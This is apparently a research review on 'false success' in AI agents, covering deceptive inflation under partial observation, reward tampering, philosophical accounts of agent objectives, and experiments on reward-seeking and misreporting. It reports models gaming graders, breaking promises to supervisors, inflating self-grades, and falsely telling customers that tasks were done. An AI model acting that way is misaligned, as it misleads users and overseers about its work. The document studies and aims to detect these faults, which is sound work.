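|---|---|---|
| **Leave the valve alone** | 0 | −1.4 |
| **Try, and log any error** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Try, and hide any error** | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Training on this operator's judgments teaches the robot to hide errors. A more suspicious operator would prevent this. If the operator believes that more than 5/7 of blank logs mean a hidden failure, a blank log looks worse to them than an error message, and leaving errors visible looks best.

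Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", where a policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate it more than the best policy would. The opposite fault is "overjustification", where a policy gives up true value to reduce the judge's underestimation of it. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that looks best without being best has at least one of these faults.

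*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the underlying point as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the judge's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the example, hiding errors loses 1 in true value but gains 2.8 from the operator's error.

Lang and colleagues assume that the robot sees the true state, so only the judge holds a false belief here. The robot doesn't have to intend to deceive, since their definition of deception depends only on how the policy affects the judge's estimates. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents whose users see only a final report. It counts a report as deceptive if the report gives an impression of success that doesn't match what the agent did.

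Partial information is less harmful to a judge who knows how the agent behaves. If the operator knew that the robot always tries and always hides its errors, they could infer a failure from a blank log. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what they see, although the interference leaves them more uncertain. The paper also shows that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may sometimes have to interfere, for example to convey something only it knows through its choice of what to hide. Hiding information from a judge is therefore not always a sign that the agent has a different objective.

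Another remedy is to correct for the judge's beliefs. In an early experiment that trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, judges watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as a response to what the judges thought they saw. The hand would then learn that people like it to grasp the ball rather than hover in front of it.

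Even a robot that knows the judge's beliefs exactly may not be able to infer the true values from the judge's scores. The operator's score of −1.4 for a blank log fits the true values, −7 for a hidden failure and 0 for an untouched valve. It also fits 1 for a hidden failure and −2 for an untouched valve, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × −2 is also −1.4. A robot that inferred the second pair would keep hiding its errors. In four small tests with a simulated judge, Lang and colleagues found that correcting for the judge's beliefs produced the best policy three times, once by luck, while standard training never did.

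Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. They describe outcomes by features that the judge cares about, such as "valve closed" and "floor dry". If the judge always believes these two go together, the learner cannot tell from the feedback how much the judge values each one. The learner can recover the judge's values completely if the judge's beliefs vary enough across possible observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

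### Scoring an agent by a reward it cannot see

Toy environments avoid the problem because their designers can write down the true reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each test environment a reward function that the agent observes and a "performance function" that it does not. In one environment, the agent loses reward for stepping on a certain tile only when a supervisor is present. The designers want it to behave the same way when the supervisor is absent, so they judge it by the performance function. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications the performance function exists only implicitly, in what the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer can consult it.

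Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unfair to the agent, which never sees the standard it has to meet. That is some reason not to blame the agent, but the designer's objective is still unfulfilled. The boat loses the race whether or not its reward specified winning. True reward measures success at what the designer wanted, and a high observed reward or a satisfied judge is only evidence of that success.

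It is less clear whether the agent has failed at its own objective. Everitt and Hutter's agent tries to maximise u*, so if a faulty sensor misleads it about u*, it falls short by its own standard as well as the operator's. A reward-seeker that receives the same false reward falls short only by the operator's. The two agents may still behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper.

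## What makes something an agent's objective

Suppose a robot learned to close valves by trial and error, using a sensor that, throughout training, read "closed" only when the valve was closed, and always when it was. The robot now works in a building where the sensor has stuck. It turns the handle, gets a "closed" reading from an open valve, and stops. The robot has succeeded if its objective was a "closed" reading, but has only appeared to succeed if its objective was a closed valve, and its training record is consistent with either objective.

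Watching an agent stop doesn't establish what its objective was. Determining that requires an account of what makes an agent's inner state a desire for one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts for people and animals, and machine-learning researchers have begun to test trained AI systems for similar differences.

### Success semantics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that what a belief is about depends on when the actions it causes succeed. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into a theory called success semantics, on which a belief is true in the conditions that would guarantee that the actions it causes fulfil the desires behind them. Suppose one of the robot's internal states makes it put down the handle and leave. If the robot wants the valve closed, leaving succeeds when the valve is closed, so the state is a belief that the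 valve is closed. If the robot wants a "closed" reading, the same state is a belief that the sensor reads "closed".

Whyte defines desires similarly. A desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs involved were true. The two definitions are compatible, but they allow more than one interpretation of the robot.

| What the robot wants | The belief that makes it turn the handle | The belief that makes it stop |
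|---|---|---|
| **A closed valve** | Turning the handle closes the valve | The valve is closed |
| **A "closed" reading** | Turning the handle produces a "closed" reading | The sensor reads "closed" |

Both rows satisfy both definitions and imply the same behaviour in training. We can use success semantics to choose between them only if we can establish what at least some desires are for without relying on beliefs.

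### Endings that reinforce behaviour

Whyte looked for this starting point in learning. In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), he argued that some basic desires are for whatever ends them and reinforces the behaviour that led there. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the idea roughly as follows. A desire is for G if and only if:

1. The desire causes an action, the action causes G, and G ends the desire.
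2. The ending of the desire makes it more likely to cause that action in future.

Getting chocolate from the fridge ends a person's desire for chocolate and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time they want some. Requiring the second effect rules out Wittgenstein's punch in the stomach and the glass of sour milk in Chandler's example as what a hungry man wants, because he won't seek out either the next time he is hungry.

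The rule works less well for the robot. Turning the handle closed the valve, which made the robot stop and made it more likely to turn the handle next time. But turning the handle also produced the "closed" reading, which had the same effects. The closed valve and the reading are part of the same causal chain, so both meet the conditions.

False beliefs cause further trouble, as Whyte recognised. Someone who wants real cherries may eat a convincing imitation, lose the desire, and return to the same shop next time, without getting what they wanted. Conversely, if a friend slips cherries into someone's bag unnoticed, that person's desire to have cherries is fulfilled, but the desire persists and they learn nothing from its fulfilment.

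Whyte's solution was to count only what would end the desire and reinforce the behaviour under normal conditions. To explain "normal", Whyte proposed that G must keep both effects however much the agent's perception improved. A better palate would expose the imitation cherries, so they were not what the person wanted. Defining normal conditions as those in which the agent gets what it wants would make the account circular, and defining them as the usual conditions would fail because an agent may usually be wrong.

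Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) objected that what counts as an improvement depends on what the agent wants. A camera pointed at the valve is an improvement for a robot that wants the valve closed, but a robot that wants a "closed" reading would do better with a sharper view of the sensor. One could count every increase in the ability to tell things apart as an improvement, but the extra perception might change what the agent wants. Someone who developed a much finer palate might come to want only cherries of a particular acidity, and a robot retrained to use a camera might acquire a new objective.

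Shaw's account of normal endings relies on biological function instead. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, but it is presumably after food, because catching flies kept its ancestors alive. A trained robot has a history too. If its designer tied the reward to the sensor, the robot was rewarded for the reading, and closing the valve without a reading would have earned nothing. By this standard, training gave the robot the objective of getting readings, unless the relevant history is that operators kept the robots that closed valves.

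Fulfilling a desire can also fail to reinforce any behaviour. Heathwood wanted Froot Loops, got them and hated them, so Whyte's rule seems to imply that he never wanted them. *Desire's Own Reasons* distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the agent who has it, and reinforcement seems to depend more on whether the agent is satisfied.

### Chandler's objection and a repair

Whyte's rule can't account for some desires. Being cremated, for example, can't reinforce the behaviour of the person who wanted it. To account for these desires, Whyte planned to start with the basic ones, use them to work out the truth conditions of the beliefs they combine with, and then use those beliefs to work out what the remaining desires are for.

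Chandler argues that this plan can't work. Suppose the robot has a basic desire for a full battery, and one of its internal states makes it go left both when it wants to charge and when it is working on the valve. Under Whyte's definition, a belief's truth must be enough for success with every desire it combines with, including the one about the valve. So we can't tell what the state means without already knowing what that desire is for, but we were supposed to use the state's meaning to find that out. If the state affected only charging, its meaning would be clear, but we couldn't use it to work out what the desire about the valve is for.

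In a footnote, Chandler also doubts the last step of the plan, because acting on true beliefs often guarantees more than the agent cares about. If the robot rightly believes that the handle and the sensor both work, turning the handle is bound to produce both a closed valve and a "closed" reading, so the definition doesn't determine which one the robot wanted.

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, proposes starting from simpler desires than Whyte did. Fake chocolate can end a desire for chocolate without satisfying it, but it can end a desire for a chocolate-like taste only by providing that taste. Desires for tastes, pleasures and other experiences, which Shojaeenejad calls "immediate desires", don't depend on what the agent believes. They determine the content of a first set of beliefs, which determine the content of a further set of desires, and so on. Shojaeenejad also adopts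 Bence Nanay's suggestion that a true belief need only make success more probable. Building up content in this order may avoid Chandler's problem, because the first beliefs get their content from immediate desires alone, whatever other desires they later combine with.

The repair implies that the robot, at the lowest level, wants sensor readings, since these are its nearest equivalent to tastes. A sensor stuck on "closed" therefore gives it what it wants even if the valve is open. The robot can want the valve itself closed only if it also has beliefs about what causes its readings. The robot that taped over its sensor and then felt for the end of the handle's travel has such beliefs and acts on them, but one that only turns the handle until "closed" appears may have none.

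### Desire and the reward system

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) argues that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. By "reward" they mean whatever sets off the brain's learning signal, not a pleasant feeling. On this view, a person wants the valve closed if representing it as closed tends to set off that signal.

A mistaken representation can set off the learning signal just as an accurate one can. The person still desires what the representation is about, not the representation itself, so a false belief that the valve is closed can drive learning while the desire remains unfulfilled. In Olds and Milner's rats, by contrast, the current presumably set off the signal without any representation of food or anything else, so the signal could occur even if nothing the rats desired had happened.

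The theory doesn't settle what the robot wants. An internal state triggers the robot's learning signal, and during training that state was active only when the valve was closed and the sensor read "closed". Whether the robot wants the valve closed depends on which of the two the state represents. Using success semantics to decide this would be circular, because it explains what beliefs represent by what desires are for.

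### Reading the objective from the specification

A robot, unlike a person, has a designer, and the designer's specification is the robot's objective if the robot uses it to choose actions. Ring and Orseau's agents and Hibbard's model-based agents use their utility functions this way, so those functions are their objectives, and each function's definition shows whether it refers to readings or to valves. The designer's purpose is also the natural standard for a device with nothing inside it that resembles a desire, such as a thermostat.

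The specification is a poor guide to an agent's objective if its only role was to shape the agent during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to that end rather than look for the coin named in the specification.

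### What reward instils in a trained agent

Alex Turner argued in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022) that we should not expect an agent to want reward just because it was trained with reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's parameters, which strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If turning the handle earns a reward, the adjustment makes the robot more likely to turn it again, even if the robot has no concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process.

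Turner's argument leaves open the possibility that some trained agents have reward as their objective. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker has that objective by definition, but a trained agent's objective has to be investigated.

Two habits can also earn the same reward. "Turn until the valve is closed" and "turn until the sensor reads closed" do so in every training episode, so reward can't explain why the robot learns one rather than the other. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the result depends partly on which patterns of thought were likelier to begin with.

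In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes considers agents that learn both a model of the world and how desirable the things in that model are. The agent can't look up the reward function and only observes the rewards it receives. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, a simple procedure adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. For example, if the agent rated a scenario at 10 and then received −5, the procedure lowers the rating. Because the procedure involves no understanding of the world, it can easily adjust the rating of the wrong thing.

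Once the agent can predict a reward accurately, there is no error left, so the adjustments stop. The first concept that predicts the reward well therefore tends to remain what the agent wants. Byrnes gives the example of people who learn as children that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and find out years later that signals in their brains predict it too. The discovery doesn't make them want the signals. By the same reasoning, a robot that learned about readings before it had any concept of a valve might go on wanting readings, while one that already understood plumbing might have come to care about the valve instead.

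Byrnes also suggests that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input, which would make the reading the more likely objective. The agent may end up with a mixture of objectives. Most people want to feel good but also care about other things, and Byrnes expects that an agent of this kind could similarly acquire a weak desire for reward among its other desires. The robot might want both a closed valve and a "closed" reading, in which case the stuck sensor satisfies only its desire for the reading.

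### Separating the candidates by experiment

To find out which objective a trained agent has, an experimenter must create a situation where the candidate objectives call for different actions, and make sure the agent has detected the difference. Suppose a robot is turning a handle to close a valve, and its sensor sticks at "closed" while the valve is still open. If the robot hasn't detected the fault, it will stop turning whether its objective is to close the valve or to get the "closed" reading. Once it has detected the fault, it will keep turning only if its objective is to close the valve.

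Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind on language models. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users or developers want or what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. These usually coincide, so the researchers gave the models false beliefs under which the two conflict. Because a model might suspect a test if its prompt stated these beliefs, they instead trained the models further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though the beliefs were true.

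They trained two copies of each model. The documents for one copy implied that the grader prefers some feature f and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. In one version, f was the use of list comprehensions, a compact way to write repeated operations in the programming language Python, and the opposite was the use of for-loops. They then compared how often the two copies produced f:

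grader gap = rate of f if the grader prefers f − rate of f if the grader prefers the opposite

The gap ranges from 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows the other authority. A single copy would not have been enough, since it might write more list comprehensions because the documents had drawn attention to them, or because it inferred that users wanted them too.

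Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On coding style, the grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. They also set honesty against task completion by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

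| Stage of training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it thought the grader rewarded. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, so the difference between the copies is more informative than the percentage for each.

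To check the method, they trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please one authority each. On short Python tasks, the measured gaps always favoured the authority each copy was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The results are compatible, since the two models may have had different amounts or kinds of training. But they suggest that reinforcement learning does not always make a model follow its grader.

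If a model like the late version of o3 submits a broken program and the grader passes it, the developers' objective has not been achieved. But the model may still have achieved what its choices were directed at, even if it knows the program is broken.

### The effect of varied training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

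Suppose a designer runs 1,000 training episodes. If they all involve valves, seeking closed valves and seeking reward each have 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If the designer spreads the episodes evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind has only 10 chances, while reward-seeking still has 1,000, provided that what the agent learns about seeking reward in one task carries over to the others. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

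Traits can also spread without being rewarded themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A second trait, which the reward function ignored, became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A tendency to seek "closed" readings could spread in the same way, even if the designer inspected every valve and rewarded only closed ones.

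The designer could try to break the correlation by including stuck sensors in training, so that stopping at a false reading earns no reward. This would work against a robot that seeks readings, but not against one that seeks the inspector's approval, which would also close the valves. Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to remove for the same reason. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants earns as much reward as one that pursues what its developers want, so training doesn't penalise it.

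### When the objective stays indeterminate

Some agents appear to have different objectives in different situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but like the regular version, it refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. It complied when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so a model may seek reward when it writes code but not in conversation.

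A large grader gap also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. The model may want approval for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The motivation matters for false success because a model that wants approval for its own sake gets what it wants as soon as a grader mistakenly passes its work. A model that wants to avoid modification fails if its developers later find the fault and retrain it.

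The evidence about a valve robot's objective can be much clearer. If the robot knows its sensor is stuck on "closed" but keeps turning the handle, whether or not anyone is watching or scoring it, the best explanation is that it wants the valve closed. If it stops, or tapes over the sensor as soon as it has the chance, it wants the sensor to read "closed". A robot that wants the valve closed but stops too early because it doesn't know about the fault has failed to achieve its own objective.

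A simpler robot might have just one internal state, which switches on at a "closed" reading and stops the arm. It can't represent the valve separately from the reading, so no experiment could make it aware of a mismatch between them. Shojaeenejad's account suggests that the robot wants the reading, while its designer's purpose suggests that its objective is a closed valve. When the sensor sticks, only one of these descriptions implies that the robot has achieved its objective, but both predict exactly the same behavior.

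## What experiments show about agents and their own success

A simulator or database can record whether a task is finished without relying on what the agent says. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use such records to compare agents' actions against the reward they collected or the success they reported. Most of the models tested are small or have since been surpassed, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

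### A reward the agent can give itself

In Metoyer's key-and-door task, agents that could reset their own "needs" almost always failed, even though resetting yielded much less reward than doing the task. Most agents without the reset succeeded.

Each agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. A need is just a number, which starts each episode at 0.5 and rises until the agent does something to relieve it. Squaring the three numbers and adding them gives a total, D, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's reward at each step is the amount by which D falls, or a penalty if D rises. Over an episode of t steps, everything cancels except the first and last values:

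(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ ≤ 0.75

D can't fall below zero, so the agent can never get more than 0.75 in reward from its needs in an episode. It gets all of this by pressing the reset once at the start. The needs then grow again, which reduces its total reward, and later presses only recover what it has lost.

An agent that reaches the goal quickly receives a reward of almost 1 on top of this. An agent that never reaches it can receive at most 0.75, while one that presses the reset and then does the task can receive about twice as much. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the rooms, and each had a route to the goal that would give at least 1.46 after a small discount for delay. The trained agents received about 0.7. This calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, and the trained agents saw only part of it. But the agents without the reset had the same limited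 view, and most of them solved the task.

The agents therefore abandoned the task because they failed to learn, even though abandoning it did not maximise their reward. Their choices stayed close to random. Nearly all reached the goal by chance at some point, usually early in training, but few learned to do it again. Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that chooses at random among its seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which may be enough to collect most of the 0.75. The frequent rewards for resetting could then keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

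Charging the agent for each press restored the task, as results from one version of the experiment show.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| **The task only** | 11 of 20 |
| **The task and relieving needs, with no reset** | 20 of 20 |
| **The same, with a free reset** | 1 of 20 |
| **The same, with a charge of 0.01 per reset** | 3 of 20 |
| **The same, with a charge of 0.1 per reset** | 20 of 20 |

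The extra reward helped when the agent had to earn it and was worse than nothing when the agent could give it to itself.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box because nothing else would bring it more reward. Metoyer's agents did badly even when judged by reward, since they collected less than half of what was available. The three numbers representing their needs stayed low, but this doesn't show that the agents felt content or believed they had reached the goal.

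### Models that grade their own work

Tampering does bring the most reward in Africa and Ting's experiment. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | No | An external score |
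| **Grades ignored** | Yes | An external score |
| **Self-graded** | Yes | Its own grade |

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

A self-graded model gets the highest reward by always giving itself the top grade. Its reward then doesn't depend on the quality of its work, which may be why the two models differed. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks, but Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

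The condition in which grades were ignored separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92.

The remaining 0.55 looks like a sincere mistake, because the model gained nothing by giving a high grade. But some of this apparent overconfidence may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, models whose grades did not count showed little or no grade inflation.

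The grades in the self-graded condition are even weaker evidence of what the model believes, because training rewarded high grades whether or not they were deserved. A designer could similarly train a robot to say "closed" by rewarding it each time it said so.

### Claims of success to customers

Agents also falsely claim success when they do not control their own reward. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark. The agents came from eight model families and handled requests about flights, shopping and phone service. One airline agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no such change.

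The database showed that the agents had failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for claims of success, such as "has been processed", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human check of 200 of the clear cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

| Type of request | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures |
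|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | 393 | 45% |
| **Retail** | 895 | 47% |
| **Telecom** | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom conversations, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. The agent may learn from the customer that a repair has not worked, or be less inclined to claim that it has. Either would explain the low figure, but telecom requests also differ from the others in subject and in how the agent solves them. Only one of the three domains allowed independent checking, so Advani treats the result as an observation, not as proof that such checking prevents false success.

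Advani found a higher rate of false successes, 75.8%, on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the result does not depend on how they phrase a message. The rate covers 1,879 failed runs, of which 1,425 ended with a claim of success. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never recorded "fail", so their reports gave no information about how the task had gone. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without a report. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs, and if those count as failures too, the rate falls to about 49%.

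False claims also mislead other AI systems. Advani asked five language models to judge whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and used AUC to measure how well each judge separated false successes from real ones. AUC is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. A simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Like Lang and colleagues' operator, who sees only a log, the judges went by how the work looked. They rated honest failures as more likely to be failures than false successes, although the agent had failed in both.

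### Scoring the outcome and the report separately

A benchmark that gives a single score for success can't show whether an agent failed at the task or finished it without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that separates the two. VIGIL gives a model tasks in a simulated house, such as turning on a lamp or opening a fridge. The model sees only the view from a camera on its body and gets no signal about whether an action has worked. It has to end the task itself by reporting the result.

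Each run gets two scores. W is 1 if the goal holds in the simulated world at the end, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 only if W is 1 and the model also ends the run with a correct report.

| What happened | W | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamp on, model reports success** | 1 | 1 |
| **Lamp on, model reports failure or never reports** | 1 | 0 |
| **Lamp off, model reports success** | 0 | 0 |
| **Lamp off, model reports failure** | 0 | 0 |

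W corresponds to plain fulfilment, since the goal was for the lamp to be on and W measures whether it is, regardless of what the model believes. B adds a condition much like the epistemic requirement that some philosophers place on benefit. Like Forrester, it counts neither a false success nor an unrecognised one as a success.

Chen and colleagues tested each of 20 models on 1,000 tasks. Two of the models changed the world equally well but had very different B scores.

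| | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| **B** | 37.1% | 17.4% |
| **Runs that reached the goal but ended without a report** | 17 of 404 | 201 of 399 |
| **Reports of success when the goal was not reached** | 353 | 49 |

InternVL lost half of its successes because it did not report them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps, like the robot that goes on turning the handle of a closed valve. It was about as good as Doubao at the household tasks but much worse at stopping once they were done, so B alone makes it look far worse at the tasks themselves.

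Doubao claimed success falsely about seven times as often as InternVL, but this doesn't lower its B score, because a run that misses the goal scores 0 whatever the model reports. Chen and colleagues' counts imply that, on tasks where the model had to bring something about, about 43% of Doubao's reports of success were true, compared with about 68% of InternVL's. An operator told that a valve is closed therefore has more reason to believe InternVL, even though its B score is lower.

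A correct report need not show that the model knows it has succeeded, either. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every run had ended with a report of "success", leaving the models' actions unchanged, and InternVL's B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%. A model that always reported success would be right whenever it reached the goal, even if it couldn't tell that it had. B therefore resembles a requirement of true belief more than one of knowledge or awareness, though it tests the model's reports rather than its beliefs.

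W also does not correspond to fulfilment in one of the eight kinds of task, where the model only has to report an object's state. In one example, the camera shows a closed microwave. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", but Doubao reported "open". W records only whether the microwave's state was visible at the end, so B is the only informative measure for this kind of task.

### A robot's believed and actual success

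*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' "believed success" with their actual success. The researchers connected the models to a simulated robot with a wheeled base and one arm. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on some shelves, and then swap the mug and the cube. Swapping is harder because the robot can carry only one object at a time, so it must first put one of the two down somewhere else. When the model ended a task, it recorded whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared this record with the positions of the objects in the simulator.

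| Model | Swapping tasks attempted | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 16 | 100% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 306 | 75.5% |
| **Qwen3 Coder** | 320 | 66.2% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 81 | 44.4% |

DeepSeek recorded a success every time, including about 75 swaps that had failed. Qwen and GPT-4.1 also overestimated their success. Claude never failed, so its perfect record doesn't show whether it would have noticed a failure.

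Shaji and colleagues use "belief" to mean the status that the model recorded. They have some reason to use the word, because these records could affect what the robot did later. The system stored them in a memory that the model could search before its next attempt. A false record of success could then make a bad plan look good, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen became slightly worse at swapping as it accumulated memories. Some models also refused to start a task, which they attribute to a false belief that the task was already done.

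A stored record can mislead the robot later even if the model did not believe it when writing it. Orseau and Ring's point about memory applies here, since an agent that relies on a false record can be deceived by it however it came to be false. The record shows what information the robot will have later, but not what the model believed at the time.

### Mistake, habit or lie

Suppose three robots each report "closed" beside an open valve. The first believes the valve is closed. The second reports "closed" at the end of every job and has no belief about this valve. The third believes the valve is open and wants the operator to think it is closed. If the objective was a closed valve, none of them has achieved it, but only the first is deluded about the valve. The third may have got what it wanted, if it was acting to win the operator's approval. Determining whether it was would take tests like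 those Højmark and colleagues ran on what models seek.

The two AppWorld designs that Advani left out recorded a status in 2,602 runs, and it was "success" every time. Habit is the best explanation, because a report that never varies with the outcome is poor evidence of any belief about it. Habit may also explain many of the false reports of success in VIGIL. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of these reports came when the model had made no measurable progress towards the goal. The model may have badly misjudged the situation, or it may have reported success to end the run. Chen and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish the two.

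Some evidence also points to real mistakes. Chen and colleagues repeated the tasks with two extra signals, which indicated when an object was out of reach and when something was blocking the model's path, but not whether the model had reached the goal. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's runs that ended in a false report fell by 23 percentage points, which suggests that the model had often not detected that its actions were failing. But its B score rose by less than one point, so it mostly stopped making false claims without replacing them with correct reports of success.

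In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. Its reasoning typically explained why the requested action should have worked and concluded that it had, without checking the database. This reasoning seems to have led the model to a false belief, but it could also be a justification for a message the model was going to send anyway, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produces its answer.

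A false report is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it. That intention is hard to establish from a transcript, even one that contains plain evidence of failure. In one run collected in *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model had to download the proceedings of a physics conference dated 2033 and summarise them. The file it saved contained only an error message, but the model wrote a summary anyway and reported that the work was complete. The error message was available to the model, but that doesn't show that the model took it into account.

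### What a model's internal states can reveal

Xu and colleagues looked inside three open models for signs that a report would be false. They gave each model some tasks that it could complete and others that it could not, because a tool was broken, for example, or a file did not exist. They then labelled 3,210 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed and reported as complete** | 1,431 | Faithful |
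| **Task not completed, and the model said so** | 839 | Faithful |
| **Task not completed, but reported as complete** | 940 | Unfaithful |

Xu and colleagues recorded language models' internal representations, the numbers they compute as they process text, at every step. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use these numbers to estimate the risk that the final report will be unfaithful. The probes use the model's state at the first step, at the last few steps of the work, and just before it writes its final response. On tasks kept out of training, they reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judge reached 0.83 to 0.84, even though it could read the final report.

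So before the model writes a report, its internal states contain information about whether the report will be false, though it is less clear what that information is. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, while most of the faithful ones came from tasks that the model completed. A probe that detected only whether a task was impossible would have an AUC of about 0.8 on this mixture. To reach 0.91 or more, the probes must also have distinguished false reports from honest admissions of failure. If the test runs had the same mixture as the whole collection, the probes correctly distinguished at least about three in four pairs of one false report and one honest admission.

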